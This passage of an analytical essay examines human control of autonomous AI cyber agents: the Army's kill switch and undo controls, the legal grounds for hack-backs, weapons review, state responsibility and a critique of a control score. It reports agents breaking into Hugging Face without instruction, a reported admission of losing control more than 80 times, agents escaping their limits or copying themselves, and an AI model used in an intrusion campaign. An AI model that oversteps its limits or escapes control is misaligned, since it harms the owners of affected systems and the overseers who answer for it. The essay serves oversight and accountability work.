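Administrators can adjust the "confidence thresholds" the system must meet before it takes each level of response. They might require 80% confidence for a one-hour block and 99% for isolating a server. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, the "master kill switch" has to stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and the undo function has to reverse commands that agents sent through the security tools.

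Most of these controls depend on the Army owning the network.

| Control | On the Army's own network | On someone else's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Draws on the Army's own sensors and records | Can still measure whether traffic is hostile, but not who depends on the machine |
| Audit trail | Records each command, and sensors can show its effects | Records each command, but may miss its effects |
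| Master kill switch | Stops actions that have not yet happened | Works if the agent runs on the Army's server, but cannot recall a completed action |
| Undo function | Tells a security tool to reverse its own command | Mostly fails, because it needs a second entry and perhaps a backup that nobody made |

The undo function matters most. If the system wrongly isolates an Army computer, an administrator can reconnect it within minutes, and the Army itself suffers the consequences of the mistake. A good record on the Army's own network would therefore be weak evidence that it could safely automate responses elsewhere.

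Griffin is still a pilot. The Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October, for a combined $2.6 million (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). Pugh says the agents would respond with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously" (AFCEA, *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*). Eubank expects a similar progression for the agents his command builds itself. He said that none had strayed yet and that the command wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

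### A foreign server that belongs to a hospital

Suppose an attacker hijacks a server that a foreign hospital uses to pass laboratory results to its wards, and sends commands from it to an electricity company. At 2 a.m., the company's automated defence system detects the commands. It is 98% confident that the server is attacking, and it is authorised to disable any server when its confidence exceeds 95%.

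The confidence threshold cannot prevent the mistake because the system is correct that the server is attacking. Checking who uses the server and what depends on it would catch the problem.

| Time | Check or action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | The system blocks the server's address at home | The commands stop arriving from that server |
| 5 seconds | The system looks up who holds the address | A telecoms company with thousands of customers |
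| 10 minutes | An analyst examines the server's security certificate and older records | The hospital's name |
| 50 minutes | The analyst calls the other country's emergency response team | The hospital confirms and disconnects the machine safely |

Avoiding the mistake takes ten minutes, and stopping the server properly takes 50. Software could read the certificate within seconds, but a person would still have to answer the question if the certificate were missing or misleading.

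The wait does the electricity company very little harm. If the attacker switches to a new hijacked machine every two minutes, and each one gets through for five seconds before the system blocks it, the company is exposed for about 25 seconds in ten minutes. Disabling the hospital's computer at once would hardly reduce this, because the attacker would switch machines anyway.

The wait would do much more harm if the hospital's computer were the only one controlling malware inside hundreds of other companies. If that malware locked 30 computers a minute, it would lock 300 during the analyst's ten minutes, and the electricity company's own block would not protect any of them. A fast response might then be worth the risk, but it should be as narrow as possible. Stopping only the attacker's program could keep the laboratory results flowing, whereas shutting down the whole computer would cut them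 off. Under the procedure in the Japanese briefing, officers look at what is running on a server before they neutralize it. That check might well reveal the laboratory software, but the officers would already have broken into a hospital's computer by then.

### The legal grounds for acting abroad

A state that disabled the hospital's computer would need a legal ground for acting in another country without that country's permission. Governments and lawyers mainly discuss self-defence, countermeasures and necessity as possible grounds.

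Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, self-defence requires an armed attack. Many states accept that a cyber operation could qualify if it did as much damage as a conventional attack, but hardly any have come close. The response must also be necessary and proportionate. Defensive software can count the machines that have stopped working, but it may be unable to predict whether a resulting blackout will kill people or end within an hour.

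Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. They must be proportionate, may not involve force and should be reversible where possible. The injured state should usually ask the other to stop first, though it can skip some preliminary steps when the matter is urgent. The main difficulty is that the other state must be responsible for the original wrong. In the example, the hospital's government has done nothing wrong, so the intended countermeasure would be an illegal act against it. An attack by ordinary criminals usually provides no basis for countermeasures unless their government failed in a duty to stop them.

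Necessity is the most tempting legal justification for automating a response because it doesn't require knowing who is responsible. The Japanese briefing says the government could invoke it if entering a foreign server violated sovereignty. The measure must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The response in the example would probably fail both conditions, because blocking at home was already working and delayed laboratory results could endanger patients.

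*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence* concludes that designers can generally foresee the effects of an offensive operation and make its software comply with the law. Automatic "hack-backs" are harder, even though defence usually looks more acceptable than attack, because the software would have to make complex legal and factual assessments by itself. An offensive operator picks a target and studies it first, whereas an automatic response hits whatever machine the attacker has chosen to use, which gives the attacker a good deal of control over what the response hits.

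People can sometimes make these assessments in advance. If police discover a control server a week before an attack, they can establish who owns it and get every approval they need. Software could then disable the server as soon as the attack began. The approval should expire quickly, as it should for any rented server. This lets software respond at machine speed while people still make the judgement, but it works only for servers that somebody has already investigated.

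### Machine speed and bounded autonomy

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) make a good case for automatic response in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, published in Canada's *Balsillie Papers*. Their example is the electricity grid, where a defence system may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while human approval takes minutes or longer. They call this mismatch the "governance latency gap". They acknowledge that fully agentic defences are still mostly conceptual, but expect the problem to grow as systems gain more freedom.

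They propose four principles. The first is to limit autonomy in advance with an "autonomy envelope", a document listing what the system may do, what it may never alter, how long it may act and what safe state it falls back to. For a power grid, the envelope might allow the system to filter network traffic but forbid it from changing the relays that protect the grid's equipment.

The second principle is to hand control to a person when the system crosses any one of several thresholds:

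*t* > *T*, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

Here *t* is how long the system has been acting and *T* is its time limit. Externality means effects on outsiders, and each τ is a limit people set beforehand. If any condition is true, the system must ask for authorization or continue with reduced powers.

The third principle is that outsiders must be able to audit each decision, using protected logs that show which versions of the model and rules were in force. The fourth is coordination across borders, such as notifying neighbouring operators of actions that may affect them.

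In the hospital example, only the externality condition would stop the system, because it has been acting for only a second, its confidence is high and the apparent risk to the electricity company is low. Yazdinejad and colleagues list effects on "external administrative domains" among the triggers for human intervention, so their rule would require a person to intervene before any action on a foreign server. Their argument for machine speed therefore supports automatically isolating one's own substation, but not automatically disabling someone else's computer.

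The rule would still fail if the system estimated externality as a score, because a system that mistook the hospital's computer for the attacker's property would predict little harm to outsiders and go ahead. Ownership should instead be a yes-or-no condition, so that the system has to ask before acting on any machine that isn't on the defender's own list. The paper also gives deception as an example of an action the envelope could allow automatically, then lists it as a trigger for human intervention, so operators would have to choose.

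Who owns a network does not always determine whether an automatic response within it is acceptable. Isolating a substation at home can disrupt a neighbouring country's grid, even though nobody enters a foreign machine, and there is no time to ask the neighbour first. The fourth principle is most useful here, because the two grid operators can agree beforehand which automatic actions each will accept and how quickly to notify the other.

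Requiring a person to decide before the defender acts on machines outside its own network delays the response. If a control server that nobody has investigated starts locking 30 computers a minute, it will lock 300 during a ten-minute check, and their owners will reasonably ask why the government waited. The government can shorten the check by keeping an analyst on duty and setting up contacts with other countries' response teams in advance. It can also have providers redirect the server's traffic while the analyst works, but if the server belongs to a hospital, the redirection must not affect the hospital's own connections.

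## Judging whether control is adequate and who answers for harm

Before a state uses an agent, somebody has to judge whether its limits and approvals are good enough, and if they fail, somebody has to answer for the harm. International law has a procedure for the first task, the legal review of new weapons. For the second, it has fairly clear rules on when a state is responsible, but its rules on blaming individuals fit autonomous agents much less well.

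### What a legal review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the normal and expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. The article does not bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States, but the ICRC argues that their general duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict leads to much the same obligation. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

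The treaty prescribes no method. The lawyers Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland have proposed nine steps for reviewing autonomous cyber tools. Reviewers first examine how the software works, how reliable it is and what safeguards it has. They then establish its expected use, decide whether it counts as a new weapon, and check that use against specific bans and general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

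For an agent built on a language model, the first step takes a lot of testing. Reviewers need to know how often the agent leaves its approved targets, particularly when its task is impossible. They also need to know how well it recognizes hospitals and what it does when it loses contact. If an agent stays within its targets in all of 100 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, and even those are weak evidence about networks unlike the test range.

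### Whether an agent that adapts can pass

The Lieber Institute asks whether these reviews can deal with AI systems that may act differently after being reviewed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that a system's performance may get worse over time. An agent can change when its supplier updates the model or its operator adds a tool. During an operation, it may also store notes that alter its later choices, or write a program that nobody has tested.

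Reviewers can assess an autonomous agent together with limits it cannot change, and ask whether the worst it could do within those limits would still be lawful. If they had to predict every step, no such agent could pass. For example, an agent may be allowed to disable only six listed machines in an isolated military fuel depot, with a program outside the model enforcing the list. Reviewers can then accept not knowing which machine it will disable first. If the same agent may enter any connected network, the worst case includes an attack on a hospital, and reviewers would be relying on the model's judgement to prevent it. The agent could therefore pass review for the first use and fail for the second. This approach works only if the limits hold, so testers should also check them against an agent that is trying to get around them.

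The duty to review a weapon also covers modifications made after the first review that alter its function. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that an update, retraining or learning in the field should trigger a new review. They also warn that a review does not cover copies an agent makes of itself afterwards. They are promoting their own system for governing agents, but both points are sound without it.

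Requiring a new review whenever an agent learns something would be unworkable if taken literally, because an agent that keeps notes learns something every few minutes. It would be better to require one when the agent gets a new model version, a new tool, a looser limit or a new kind of target. Adding another server of a kind already reviewed needs only the usual target approval. Reviewers can also approve a fixed number of identical copies of the agent in advance, but not replicas that the agent rebuilds for other devices.

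Nayak and colleagues propose that the review panel include at least one independent expert on AI governance and one specialist in the law of armed conflict. The panel's findings would go to the ICRC within 90 days of the agent being ready for use. Including the independent AI expert is a good idea because military lawyers may be unable to judge a developer's claims about a model. Few states will hand over findings that reveal how a secret weapon works, but states might agree to share a summary of the weapon's limits and test results.

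### Why spying tools escape review

Article 36 covers weapons and ways of fighting, so a tool built only to copy files generally gets no review under it. When an intelligence agency uses such a tool in peacetime, the law of armed conflict does not apply, and the agency is accountable mainly under its own country's law.

Access for spying usually allows sabotage too, so this exemption leaves a large gap. A state could close much of it by classifying agents by their permissions instead of their missions. An agent would count as a spying tool if enforced limits prevented it from altering or deleting anything, and would otherwise need a weapons review. Agencies would fairly object that almost every intrusion changes something, if only a setting that keeps a connection open. The rule would therefore need an exception for minor changes that interrupt no service, and somebody outside the agency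 should decide which changes qualify.

### What the law of armed conflict asks of an agent

Three rules matter most when a state at war carries out an attack. Distinction requires it to attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules.

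The rule on precautions is the most relevant to human control because it places duties on people that software cannot take over. If a short pause for an officer to check who owns a server would make civilians safer, the pause is arguably a feasible precaution. Skipping it could be unlawful even if the server turned out to be military. A pause in which the officer approves by reflex would not help civilians, so it would not satisfy the rule.

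Some legal scholars accept that an unsupervised autonomous attack could be lawful, but only if a commander has confirmed a military target that software can identify from technical data. The target must also be in a stable network with no civilian connections, and the agent must stop if in doubt. Stuxnet's target came fairly close to meeting these conditions, but most networks that armed forces use also serve civilians.

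### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

The detailed rules on targets and precautions apply only to "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Physical damage clearly qualifies. The Tallinn Manual records disagreement among its experts about whether disabling a system without physically damaging it also qualifies. Lawyers also dispute whether data is an object that can be damaged. Governments may therefore disagree about whether an agent that wipes a railway's timetables is carrying out an attack or an ordinary military operation.

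The Lieber Institute gives the example of two allied states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems, but its effects spread to civilian systems, with severe consequences. State A considers this an attack, so it has to verify targets and weigh the civilian harm. State B considers it an ordinary operation and does not consider itself bound by those rules. Both must still take "constant care" to spare civilians, which is a much vaguer duty.

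The institute warns that State B's reading encourages states to design operations that have as much effect as possible while staying just below the threshold. An autonomous agent adds the risk of crossing the threshold by accident. For example, lawyers may classify an operation as disruption, but the agent then restarts a pump and burns out its motor. Planners should therefore apply the rules on attacks whenever the agent's limits would let it damage equipment or cut off a service that civilians need. State B would have to give up some operations, but it would no longer risk carrying out an attack that nobody had assessed.

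### Whether an agent likely to escape is indiscriminate

The law also bans weapons that an attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The researchers who defined the HACCA argue that some uses of such agents may be inherently indiscriminate because the risk of losing control is too high. Instructing the agent to spare civilians would not solve this, since it may not follow its instructions once it is out of control.

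One objection is that every weapon sometimes fails, and a missile is not illegal just because 2% of launches go astray. The researchers also do not say how high the risk has to be. But a stray missile explodes once, while a stray agent may keep choosing targets for weeks. Suppose two agents each have a 2% chance of escaping. If enforced caps would hold the first to 40 machines, it would reach an average of 0.8 machines per launch by escaping. If nothing would stop the second before it reached 100,000 machines, the average would be 2,000 per launch.

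The argument is convincing for the second agent and for any self-copying program without an enforced limit. For the first agent, weighing the risk to civilians in each operation makes more sense than a ban.

### When a state is responsible

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army, is the conduct of the state. Nayak and colleagues point out that this holds whether a person or a machine performed the act. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* supports this view, treating an agent as a tool and its autonomy as a form of control people exercise in advance. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by saying that its software chose the target, though the victim must still show that the act broke an international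 obligation.

A state is harder to hold responsible when it works through outsiders. Article 8 requires the state to have directed or controlled their conduct. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, was not enough. China would therefore be responsible for what Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign if Chinese state officers ran it, but might not be if private hackers ran it with money and a list of targets from the Chinese state. In either case, the victims would first have to prove who the operators were.

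Nayak and colleagues have drafted a treaty clause that makes a state responsible for harm its agent causes while acting within the agent's authorization, whoever or whatever picked the target. The state could escape responsibility by showing both that the agent had a good enough score for human control and that the harm came from an action outside the agent's programmed limits.

That exception would be a mistake. Under Article 7 of the 2001 articles, a state is already responsible for the conduct of an officer acting in an official capacity, even when the officer exceeds orders. The clause might let a state avoid responsibility when a well-rated agent breaks into a hospital against its instructions, even though the hospital had no say in launching it.

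### Blaming a person

An officer who orders an agent to attack a hospital is as guilty as one who orders a missile strike on it. If the agent picks the hospital on its own, it may be impossible to prove a war crime, because such crimes generally require intent. Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but software cannot commit a crime, so this rule may not apply. For this reason, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons need a system of state responsibility.

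Individual blame depends partly on how much the person decided before launch. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* divides the person's control into five levels. At the first, the person fixes the target, the method and every step. At the second, the system chooses the exact technique, and at the third it chooses the whole method. At the fourth, the person names only a group of possible targets, and at the fifth only an objective. The paper is about when civilian hackers lose their legal protection from attack, but its scale is also useful for judging blame.

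It compares such an agent with a landmine. Whoever lays a mine decides in advance what will set it off, whereas an agent at the fifth level makes decisions that nobody had made when it started. At the first two levels, it is fairly easy to say that a person chose the harm. At the fifth, the stronger accusation is that somebody gave the agent far too much freedom.

That can be a serious fault in itself. Military law can punish negligence or disobedience without proof that anyone meant to hit a hospital. This is fair only if the orders stated which checks the officer had to make. A minister who approved a goal without asking for a list of targets may also be at fault.

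### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Courts in California now have to decide who is responsible when AI agents break into systems without being told to. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the intrusion at Hugging Face, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The nonprofit relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

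This law removes one defence but does not settle the case. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" accessing computers without permission, so the court may have to decide what a company knows when its agents act without its staff noticing. A hospital suing over harm from a foreign army's cyber agent would face a bigger obstacle, because courts generally give foreign states immunity from such claims.

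### A score for human control

Nayak and colleagues have tried to use a single number to judge whether control is adequate. They score a system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

| Dimension | Weight | What earns a full score | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | The state has studied the system's behaviour in all the conditions it may meet | 0.60 | 0.20 |
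| Predict | 0.25 | The state can list the targets in advance | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Override | 0.30 | A designated operator can abort at any time | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Time | 0.10 | People have hours or more between seeing an action and its becoming irreversible | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Audit | 0.10 | People outside the unit can review a log of every action | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.44 | 0.23 |

For Stuxnet, the sum is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.44. The same sum for NotPetya gives about 0.23.

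The pass mark depends on the target:

0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/*R*)

Here π is the highest probability, among the targets, that a target is civilian, and *R* is the required ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set *R* at 15, which makes the second term of the formula 0.28. If π is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28, or 0.875. If a target is certainly civilian, the pass mark is 0.98.

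All eleven real operations score below both marks. The highest score is 0.66, for Volt Typhoon's long presence in American infrastructure. A hypothetical defensive system with a public legal review, a kill switch and outside checks on its logs scores 0.91, which passes the lower mark but not the higher one.

### Testing the score

Nayak and colleagues say that the weights are illustrative, and no court has adopted a ratio of 15. The eleven operations would still fail with different weights, because at a π of 0.85 each one falls short on every dimension. The choice of π matters more. Stuxnet's target was a uranium enrichment plant. If an assessor put the chance that the plant was civilian at 20%, the pass mark would be 0.42 and Stuxnet would pass with 0.44, although its operators had little ability to stop it.

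A system can pass on its total score despite a serious failure on one dimension. A system with perfect scores on four dimensions and 0.60 on Override gets 0.88, which passes the 0.875 mark even though the formula is based on an Override score of at least 0.93. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this and say that reviewers must also check each dimension separately. But any system that passes on every dimension will also pass on the total, so the total adds nothing to those checks.

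The one example that passes, an imaginary system, could easily have failed. Nayak and colleagues had three copies of a language model rescore every case from the written criteria and a one-line summary. All three gave the system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the lower mark. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since copies of one model may share the same errors. But the system would also fail if each of its original scores were 0.04 lower. The paper therefore has no reliable example of an autonomous cyber system under adequate control.

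Some of the scoring is inconsistent too. Under the criteria, a system with no means of aborting scores 0 for Override. Nayak and colleagues say NotPetya had no built-in abort but give it 0.29. Correcting this would lower its total to 0.14. They also exclude the SolarWinds operation because people directed it, yet include Volt Typhoon. According to a 2024 advisory from the US government and its allies, Volt Typhoon's operators largely typed their commands by hand, so the operation with the study's highest score may not belong in it.

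The formula also conflicts with the law it is supposed to express. Deliberately attacking a civilian hospital is illegal however well the attacker controls the weapon, but a system used for such an attack would pass even the 0.98 mark if it had a perfect score of 1. Reviewers would do better to use the five dimensions as a list of questions and leave out the total score.

### Records a reviewer should demand

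Answering those questions requires records, which the operator usually holds. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, separately from the nonprofit. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organizations. Even a government with subpoena powers may evidently have to argue over which records it can see, so officials should settle a reviewer's right to the records before an agent starts. For a secret operation, the reviewer could be a judge or a legislator's adviser with a security clearance.

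| Record | What it should include | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | The named officer, the time, the evidence the officer saw, and whether the officer approved a target, a class or only a goal | The only evidence was the agent's own report |
| Limits | The legal review, model version, tools, permitted targets and expiry date, and what enforces each limit | A limit exists only in the prompt, or the model changed after the review |
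| Logs | Every action the agent's tools took, stored where the agent cannot alter it | The log stops when contact is lost |
| Abort tests | The time from the decision to stop until the last copy stopped, with and without a working connection | Testers stopped only one copy |
| Incident reports | Each breach of the limits, when it began, when staff noticed and whom they told | Staff reported only the breaches that outsiders had already discovered |

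The first row includes how much a person fixed before launch and how much the system decided later, which few operators now record. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* found that existing tools for overseeing AI do not log this. An operator could disguise a bare goal as a series of specific orders, so the reviewer should compare the approval with the log to see whether a person or the system first named each target.

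If a record is missing, the reviewer should assume the worst about whatever it would have covered. Otherwise, an operator could get a better result by keeping fewer records. Nayak and colleagues make a similar assumption when public reports don't cover a dimension.
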